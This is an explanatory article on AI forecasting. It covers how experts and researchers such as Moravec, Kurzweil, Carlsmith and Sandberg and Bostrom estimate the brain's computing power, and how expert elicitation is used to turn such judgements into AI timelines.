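# Expert judgement in AI forecasting: estimates of the brain's computing power, estimates of dates, and how they are combined

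## Why AI forecasters ask experts

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most paid work as well as people do. The result is an AI timeline, which ideally gives a probability for each year. Governments want timelines because security, labour and education policy all take years to change. Funders want them too, which is why Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) investigated the computing power of the human brain.

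Forecasters ask experts to interpret the related evidence because nobody can look up how much computing power the brain has or when human-level AI will arrive. No instrument measures how much computation a brain performs. Neuroscientists cannot reliably record how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal goes about its life, as Carlsmith (2020) explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, and they often don't know what task a given group of cells is doing. Forecasters of human-level AI also have no past cases to check, whereas a weather forecaster can check thousands of past days that looked like today. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, call human-level AI unprecedented and add that experts necessarily lack a track record in predicting it.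 They also point out that national security officials routinely have to act under this kind of uncertainty.

### Judgement as an input and as an output

Experts can supply either an input to a forecasting model or the forecast date itself. The usual input is a brain compute estimate, which is an estimate of how many arithmetic steps per second would be enough to perform the tasks a human brain performs.

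Suppose an expert judges that 10¹⁶ steps per second would be enough. If an affordable computer performs 10¹⁴ today, and computers at that price get ten times faster every five years, an affordable computer will reach the expert's number in ten years. The expert didn't estimate a date and may have no opinion about one. Whoever built the model supplied the growth rate and the assumption that AI arrives when the hardware does.

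When an expert gives 2040 as the year, that answer combines views on hardware, algorithms, investment and regulation, and nobody else can see how much weight each one got. If the growth rate in a model is wrong, anyone can change it and redo the calculation, but to revise a date given on its own, they have to ask the expert again. Forecasters widely use both kinds of judgement. The AI Impacts surveys collect dates from AI researchers, while Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model uses an estimate of the brain's computing power as an input.

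### Units and probabilities

FLOP/s measures computing power as the number of floating point operations a machine performs each second. A floating point operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, which the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. A person who takes ten seconds to multiply 3.2 by 4.1 on paper works at 0.1 FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the billion-dollar supercomputer Fugaku performs about 4 × 10¹⁷.

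An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Fugaku is about 4,000 times as fast as the V100, so they are between three and four orders of magnitude apart. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ so much that people compare them in orders of magnitude and consider the difference between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ small.

For dates, a probability distribution over years is more useful than a single year, which doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. The distribution divides 100% of the forecaster's belief among the possible dates. For example, a forecaster might give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 25% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 75% by 2070 and 85% by 2100, leaving 15% for "later or never". A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so this forecaster's 10% quantile is 2030 and the 75% quantile is 2070. The median is the 50% quantile, here 2045. Forecasters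 prefer the median to the average partly because an average date can't be calculated if AI may never come, but in this example the median is still 2045. Reporting only the median would leave out the 10% chance that AI arrives by 2030, which may matter most to a government planning for emergencies.

A single combined forecast doesn't show whether the experts disagree with each other or are each uncertain. For example, two groups of ten experts could both give an average chance of 50% that human-level AI will arrive by 2040. In one group, all ten say 50%, and they agree that nobody knows. In the other, five are certain it will arrive by then and five are certain it won't. That group contains two camps that each reject the other's evidence, and at least five of its members are badly wrong.

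### Moravec and Kurzweil

Two people did the most to establish the practice of predicting when AI will arrive by comparing brains with computers. One was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who made such forecasts from the 1970s onward and later described how they had changed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He started from the observation that his mainframe was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time, so matching a whole nervous system would require a much more powerful computer. His first estimate, written up in 1974, compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In his 1978 paper *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that existing computers fell short by a factor of one million and thought that the gap could be closed in ten years.

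His better-known calculation starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998) sets it out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The retina, on his account, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. That gives:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

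The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He then projected the historical fall in the price of computing forward to estimate when a cheap machine would match it.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection.

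| Forecast | Basis of the brain estimate | Operations per second | When hardware would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |
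| Kurzweil, 2001 | Neurons × connections × rate | 2 × 10¹⁶ | In a $1,000 computer around 2023 |

These numbers depend heavily on judgement. Moravec's estimate rose tenfold between the 1980s and the 1990s because he changed how he scaled up from the retina to the brain. He switched from neuron count to volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. He also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one thirtieth of the computing power Moravec assigned to a human, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This check is weak because he gave no independent source for that efficiency.

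In the table, Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's last one, yet his date is seven years earlier. His growth curve explains the earlier date. He held that the growth of computing was itself speeding up, and he assumed that brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He also argued that an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move the date by only a few years. This is true as long as growth stays fast. A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and by 6.6 years if it doubles every two years.

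Growth did not stay that fast. The V100's price and speed work out at about 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000 in 2020, some 2,000 times short of Kurzweil's mark with three years to go. The same chip was comfortably ahead of Moravec's forecast from the 1980s. (The comparison is rough, since the three men did not count quite the same kind of operation.)

### Hardware without software

The standard objection to predicting AI's arrival from hardware alone is that a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program. Moravec heard this early on from his own adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. McCarthy held that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI but that researchers lacked the theory, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins to develop.

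Kurzweil accepted the point, calling brain-equivalent hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He argued that scientists would copy the software from the brain itself, since brain scanning was improving exponentially. In his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, notes that he argues for fast progress in software without measuring it in years or against progress in hardware. Software could therefore improve exponentially and still arrive decades late.

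Moravec gave a more empirical reply in his 1998 paper. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about one million instructions per second because budgets shrank and more groups shared the money. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, and programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. Chess was an exception because computer companies kept lending chess programmers their best machines, and chess programs improved throughout the earlier period. This is decent evidence that weak hardware had been holding AI back, but it does not show that better hardware is enough to produce the software. Moravec himself attributed the progress in chess to "a handful of good ideas" as well as faster hardware.

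Machine learning has changed the form of the objection. Developers now produce much of their software by training, in which a program runs repeatedly on examples while an automatic procedure adjusts it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on about 5 million games. Carlsmith points out that the hardware to run a system is therefore not enough, because someone also needs the much larger amount of computing it takes to train it. But training also partly answers the objection to the brain comparison, because it turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. An estimate of the computing needed for training therefore includes some of the difficulty of producing the software, which Moravec and Kurzweil had to argue about separately. Newer forecasting models use the brain estimate to help estimate how much computing training will take.

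### When it makes sense to ask

Moravec and Kurzweil acted as their own experts, and each used a single figure for the brain's computing power in his calculation. The more disciplined alternative is expert elicitation, in which researchers follow a set procedure to collect experts' judgements about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities or ranges. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, set out conditions for it in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014).

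He warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. It should build on the best research available, and it makes sense only when decision makers will still know too little, despite that research, by the time they must act. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* makes the same argument about policy decisions that cannot wait for conclusive evidence, and sets out a seven-step procedure for health questions.

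Evidence about the brain's computing power is indirect and scattered across several fields: how often neurons fire, how many synapses connect them, how much energy they use, and how closely artificial networks can imitate part of the visual system. Making an estimate requires deciding which biological details matter to thinking and which a computer could leave out, and neuroscientists should be better at that than people outside the field.

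Morgan's other condition, that there are people whose knowledge helps them predict, is harder to meet. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, his slides for a talk based on the article, he says that on many topics there are people who know a great deal but have little or no basis for an informed prediction. He is more doubtful about questions that depend less on natural science and well-tested models and more on how people and societies behave. If the experts know nothing relevant to the question, a careful procedure will only make their guesses look credible.

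By that standard, expert judgement is sounder for estimating the brain's computing power than for estimating dates. How much computation would match a brain is a question of fact, though an obscure one. When AI will match humans also depends on investors, governments and chip factories, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of those. Researchers' dates still have some value because they know which technical problems remain, but their expertise covers only part of the question.

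Even a well-chosen expert needs careful questioning. Words like "likely" are too vague to be useful. When members of a committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on such words, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied across four orders of magnitude, and some people's "likely" overlapped with other people's "not likely". Numerical estimates can also be biased, because people judge an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind, and once they have named a figure they tend to stay too close to it. This usually makes them overconfident, so they give ranges that are too narrow. For more than two decades, for example, physicists' recommended values for the speed of light had error ranges that excluded today's best measurement.

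Morgan's remedy is to ask for the extremes first and the best guess last. He illustrates it with a colleague who has often driven to the airport. Asked for the longest the drive could take in normal traffic, the colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he recalls that it once took 60 minutes and he missed his flight, so he raises his maximum to 65. He then puts the shortest time at between 25 and 30 minutes, and gives a 98% chance that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and a 65% chance that it takes more than 40. A straight line between those last two points puts his median at about 45 minutes, which he had first given as the maximum. An interviewer who had stopped at his first answer would have got the distribution badly wrong, even for a familiar trip.

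Unlike a pollster, Morgan looks for experts who together represent every major school of thought in the field, rather than a representative sample. He generally prefers to show the range of their answers rather than merge them. If two experts hold very different theories of how the brain works, a blend of their distributions may describe what neither of them believes. He also rules out merging when the result will feed a non-linear model, in which equal steps in the input do not produce equal steps in the output. Dating AI from a brain estimate involves such a model. In the example of the affordable computer, raising the estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s adds five years to the forecast, and so does raising it from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, although the second increase is ten times as large.

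## What "the computing power of the brain" means

We can measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s by counting the floating point operations it does each second. As far as anyone knows, the brain doesn't do floating point operations, so when people say that it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they are talking about how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does. They use "the computing power of the brain" for at least four different amounts, which can be many orders of magnitude apart, and it isn't entirely clear which one Moravec and Kurzweil meant.

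### Bridges and bricks

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, illustrates the difficulty with an analogy. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river that already has a bridge, and wonders whether they have enough bricks. If the existing bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, they know that 100,000 is enough. They still don't know the minimum, since a better engineer might manage with half. If the existing bridge is made of steel, they first have to work out how many bricks can do the job of a given amount of steel. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no answer until they specify what they want to know.

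"The computing power of the brain" could mean the fewest FLOP/s with which any program could do everything the brain does. Studying the brain can't settle this minimum, because it depends on how good algorithms can get. For example, multiplying two large numbers in your head takes a great many nerve signals, while a computer does it in one operation. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain is better evidence about the minimum than the multiplication example suggests, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

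A brain compute estimate gives an amount of computing power that is enough to do the brain's tasks, which is easier to find than the minimum. Carlsmith defines these tasks by their inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The computer doesn't have to be conscious while it does this. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy. That assumption is generous. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the connections, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

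Simulating the brain is a different goal, because the program must also resemble the brain internally. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe whole brain emulation as building a model that matches a brain's "internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Tracking every molecule takes vastly more computing power than tracking only which cells are active. It's also hard to say how closely a program must resemble the brain to count as a simulation. A program could split its work between two halves as the brain does, yet work nothing like the brain within each half. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can set the threshold at a single number without being arbitrary.

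The last question is how many FLOP/s the first human-built system to match the brain will use. Forecasters care most about this amount, but evidence from the brain bears on it only indirectly, because it depends on which programs engineers and training procedures find. The first program to succeed might need far fewer FLOP/s than the brain's own methods would, or it might be inefficient and need far more.

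### Counting spikes

The most common way to estimate a sufficient amount of computing power is to count signals between nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. The fibre branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it usually triggers the release of a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. The size of the change is the synapse's weight. If these changes together push the voltage over a threshold, the receiving neuron fires too.

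Carlsmith calls this approach the mechanistic method, since it models the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. He reasons that whatever happens inside a cell can affect the brain's tasks only by changing the signals the cell sends out. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out most of the chemistry. His calculation is:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving per second

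10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The number of synapses is estimated from about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The firing rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy and the brain's supply is limited. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy supply can support an average of only about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. At an average of 1.8, these neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates than Lennie's estimate, but the methods may over-represent the most active cells.

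The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike covers a single addition, in which the model adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for details that this addition omits. In a real synapse, the effect of a spike rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for that. He allows at least 10 more for learning, in which synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience. The rest of the 100 is a safety margin.

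A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but most models recalculate each neuron's voltage a thousand times a second or more, even if the neuron fires only once in that time, so this takes roughly as much computation as the synapses do. A simple model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow in and out of a neuron, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both totals are within the range that Carlsmith got from synapses, and he rounds so heavily that adding the neuron and synapse estimates together doesn't change his result.

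He also adds nothing to the budget for the brain's other ways of signalling, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. For example, neurons release larger molecules called neuropeptides, but it can take several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. The brain has about as many glia, its non-neuronal cells, as neurons. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, the budget would at most double, which is small next to a range of four orders of magnitude. He is less sure about electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one cell into another. They are thought to be much less common than chemical synapses, but a model may have to update them continually.

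### Where the orders of magnitude come from

The table shows what happens to the estimate when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ranges | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1–1 spikes × 1–100 FLOP | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Neurons fire 10 times a second | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ × 10 × 1–100 | 10¹⁵–10¹⁸ |
| Neurons fire 100 times a second | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ × 100 × 1–100 | 10¹⁶–10¹⁹ |
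| The model updates every synapse each millisecond, at 1 FLOP | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ × 1,000 × 1 | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Each neuron needs its own deep neural network | 10¹¹ neurons × 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

Many older estimates used a firing rate of around 100 a second, which Carlsmith thinks is too high given the energy figures. Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations per second for each connection raises his estimate in much the same way. With his 10¹⁴ connections, one FLOP per spike and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, he would have estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of 2 × 10¹⁶.

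Updating every synapse each millisecond takes more computation because the model does arithmetic even for synapses where nothing is happening. If a synapse receives one spike a second, 999 of every 1,000 updates are wasted, unless something relevant happens there between spikes. Estimates can therefore differ by three or four orders of magnitude because of how someone writes the program, even when people agree about the biology. In practice the waste is hard to avoid. Ordinary AI chips spend much of their time multiplying by zero, and a brain model running on them could need much more computation than a count of spikes suggests.

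The estimate of 2 × 10²¹ comes from an experiment that David Beniaguev and colleagues reported in 2020. They took a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, fed it random inputs, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, NMDA. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

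This is a reason to take high estimates seriously, but it's weaker than it looks. Beniaguev's team predicted the behaviour of a model neuron rather than a living one, and they described their network's size as an upper bound, since a smaller one might also work. It's also unclear what the neuron does with that complexity. As Carlsmith notes, needing a powerful computer to predict something doesn't mean that the thing can do whatever the computer can. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but can't run software.

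There's also an argument that a neuron's structure limits how much extra computing it can do. Neurons receive most of their inputs on branches called dendrites, which can process signals before passing them on. Suppose a simple neuron model adds up 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP each, and then applies one non-linear function to the total, at 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the model instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function, the branches take 1,100 FLOP and combining their results takes another 20. The neuron can now do more complex processing with only 11% more computation. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these functions than inputs, so on these figures the computation can grow at most about elevenfold.

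But this comparison counts computation for every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's estimate counts it only for spikes, which are rare. If the model had to recalculate a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron every millisecond, his estimate could rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

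The estimate could also be too high. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use large groups of them to represent a single quantity reliably. One analysis found that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons could be described with about ten variables. A digital computer doesn't have that noise, so a program might be able to track those ten variables instead of the individual neurons. If so, even 10¹³ FLOP/s would be more than it needs.

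### The same count on a chip

One way to check the counting method is to try it on a device whose speed is already known. The V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who found a V100 and had no idea how it worked might allow one FLOP for each transistor at each tick:

2 × 10¹⁰ transistors × 10⁹ ticks per second = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

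The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the count is 200,000 times too high. The chip uses thousands of transistors for a single multiplication, and a person can't learn that by counting transistors. Emulation has the same problem. A transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, an early microprocessor, ran a thousand times slower than the original, even on a computer whose clock was about a thousand times faster.

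Studying the chip more closely might not help much either. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience techniques on a simulated 6502 processor. They could observe and alter every part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The techniques revealed interesting patterns in the data but not how the processor organises its work.

This doesn't justify dividing the brain estimate by 200,000, because synapses aren't transistors and nobody knows how many synapses it takes to do one useful piece of work. The chip calculation also counts every transistor at every tick, whether or not it switches, so it is more like the brain estimate that assumes every synapse is updated each millisecond than the one that counts spikes. The brain estimate could also be too low. If molecules inside the synapse do important work, a model made of simple synapses might not reproduce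 the brain's abilities. The V100 example does show that an estimate based on a careful count of parts can be wrong by five orders of magnitude when nobody knows what the parts are for.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The functional method avoids this problem by starting from a job that computers can already do. The forecaster finds a part of the brain that does the same job, takes the computing power a computer needs for it, and scales that figure up to the whole brain. Moravec's calculation from the retina is the best-known example.

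Carlsmith keeps Moravec's figure of 10⁹ operations per second for the retina and tries different ways of scaling it up to the whole brain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the method, the resulting estimates range from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The computing power needed to match the retina is also uncertain. Moravec counted its detection of edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to the light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks would need about 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, and scaling up from there gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. He is unsure how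 such networks would scale, and they may be bigger than they need to be. They are also closer to simulating the retina, because they are trained to reproduce its exact output, whereas Moravec's program is closer to doing the retina's task.

The other common starting point is the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, using about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the program uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because people cope better with unfamiliar kinds of picture, which gives 10¹² FLOP/s. He then assumes that the task takes up 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task therefore uses 0.01% to 0.1%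 of the brain, so the whole brain needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. With other guesses, he gets results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith admits that he made up several of these numbers. The worst is the share of the visual cortex, which may not mean anything. The visual cortex has no patch of cells dedicated to sorting photographs, and in mice even its earliest stage responds to the animal's own movements. He compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The choice of program also matters, because one that also locates each object in the picture can use 300 times as many FLOP per image.

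### What 20 watts allows

The limit method looks for a ceiling. It relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the energy cost of erasing information. Erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, must release at least this much energy:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

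Converting bits to FLOP/s depends on how many bits each operation erases. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to produce one 8-bit number starts with 16 bits and ends with 8, so it erases at least 8. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply could therefore do at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such multiplications per second. Current digital designs erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ per second.

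These would be firm limits if the brain did floating point operations, but it may do something else. In theory, a machine can carry out any computation while erasing almost nothing, as long as it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. A brain that worked this way could do things that would take a normal computer far more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. In terms of the bridge, suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar and the builders of the old bridge used 100,000 pounds. Then 100,000 bricks are enough if the old bridge is brick, but we can infer very little from the amount of mortar if it's steel.

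The better reason to believe in the ceiling is that the brain seems to use far more energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing bits. That minimum is about 0.7 kT per bit, while a typical spike in the cortex uses between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ kT. A computer that erased almost nothing would need extraordinarily precise hardware, and the brain is warm, noisy and made of fairly large parts. This argument makes the ceiling plausible, though it depends more on how cells work than on Landauer's principle.

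### How fast the brain moves information

The communication method, which Carlsmith covers only briefly, is a way to guess how much the brain computes from how much information it can move around. Computing units are no use if data can't reach them, so a well-designed machine should have a sensible balance between computation and communication.

AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power using a benchmark that measures how quickly a supercomputer can search a large random network. The unit is traversed edges per second, where an edge is a link between two points. In the brain, neurons are the points, synapses are the links, and each spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversal. AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ traversals per second. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each traversal per second, and applying that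 ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Christiano suggested comparing the brain with a single V100. By his rough estimate, the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100 moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips, so it exceeds the brain on both. If the brain's computing power is in proportion to its communication, the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would be enough to match it. The estimate is much higher if the comparison includes memory. Storing as much as the brain's synapses might hold would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

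Neither comparison deserves much weight. The balance between computing and communication in a supercomputer reflects what engineers could build and what their customers wanted, and it has changed over time. The brain evolved with different materials and had to fit inside a skull.

### From 10¹² to 10⁴³

Published estimates of the brain's computing power run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³, a range of 31 orders of magnitude. It would be easy to conclude that nobody knows anything. But most of that range appears in a single table by one pair of researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated what it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. These are five of their levels, with the figures that Carlsmith reports:

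| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes in individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome, meaning the small molecules involved in the cell's chemistry | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the computing power required for the same brain rises by 28 orders of magnitude. The figures are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spikes doesn't match the method used in the rest of the table. That method gives 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second). An error of that size hardly matters here, because the choice of level changes the result far more.

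A brain compute estimate depends on which of these levels is enough for the brain's tasks, and the table doesn't show which one is. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop behind the report, similarly objected in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the report was almost entirely about collecting data on the brain's structure. It left out system identification, which means working out what an unknown system does from how it behaves. Without that, he argued, nobody can say how much detail a model needs. The energy limit partly answers this question. If the brain's useful work can't exceed about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, a simulation that needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s or more spends nearly all its computation on chemistry that the tasks don't depend on.

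Very high figures also come from modelling the brain in finer detail. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, has given about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and about 4 × 10²⁹ for one that follows molecules in real time. The philosopher Paul Thagard got 10²¹ calculations per second by counting proteins, as well as neurons, as processors.

Estimates based only on counting spikes through synapses range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 1996 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas got about 10¹² by multiplying 10¹⁰ neurons by 1,000 synapses and 10 spikes per second, treating each spike as one bit, and dividing by 64 because supercomputers handled 64 bits at a time. Two years later Nick Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per spike, and got about 10¹⁷. His result is roughly 160,000 times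 as large. Their different figures for the brain itself (neurons, synapses and spike rate) account for a factor of 500, and their different ways of converting spikes into computer operations account for the other factor of 320.

Freitas and Bostrom still used the same basic method, as did most of the others in this group. When several such estimates are close, they don't confirm each other as independent measurements would. If counting spikes is the wrong way to measure what the brain does, all of these estimates are wrong.

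## What neuroscientists and other experts say about the brain

Counting spikes is a good method only if the brain's tasks don't depend on finer biological detail. No experiment has settled whether they do, so forecasters have asked experts. The three main attempts are an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, Carlsmith's conversations with more than 30 experts for his 2020 report, and a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists about memory. Only Carlsmith set out to learn how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks. The poll and the survey were about related questions, so applying the answers to computing power takes some care.

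### The Oxford poll

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held the workshop on 26 and 27 May 2007 to discuss whole brain emulation. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* listing, the institute invited experts from areas such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote up the results, name 13 participants. Some weren't brain scientists, such as the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord.

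At the workshop, the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed a scale for how detailed an emulation is. Sandberg and Bostrom's version has eleven levels, from broad mental functions at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. The consensus among participants appeared to be that an emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to simulate. Level 5 adds the voltages, currents and ion channels inside each neuron (10²² FLOP/s), and level 6 adds the small molecules of the metabolome (10²⁵ FLOP/s). Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that an emulation might, at least at first, need level 8 or 9, which track protein complexes.

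The participants chose a level of biological detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom converted it into FLOP/s. For the metabolome, their calculation is:

10¹⁶ compartments × 100 metabolites × 1,000 FLOP × 10,000 steps per second = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

Someone could choose level 6 without agreeing with any of these numbers. The conversion matters at level 4 too, where counting only spikes, instead of updating every connection each millisecond, would cut the figure to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The poll is therefore better evidence about biology than about computing power. The same three totals appear in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, but they come from the same calculation, so that page is not an independent source for them.

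The poll probably also overstates how much detail is needed to do the tasks a brain does. An emulation is meant to copy a particular brain, with its memories and habits. Fiala thought capturing what is specific to an individual would take at least level 4, and other participants thought it would take level 5. A computer can write software or review a scientific paper without any particular person's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked about the first emulation, which may need more detail than later ones because its builders won't yet know what they can leave out.

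It's hard to say how much weight the poll deserves, even on the biology. Sandberg and Bostrom don't report the number of respondents or the wording of the question. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are presumably more optimistic about it than their colleagues, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects. Two of the participants, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, had already published their own estimates of the brain's computing power, as had Bostrom.

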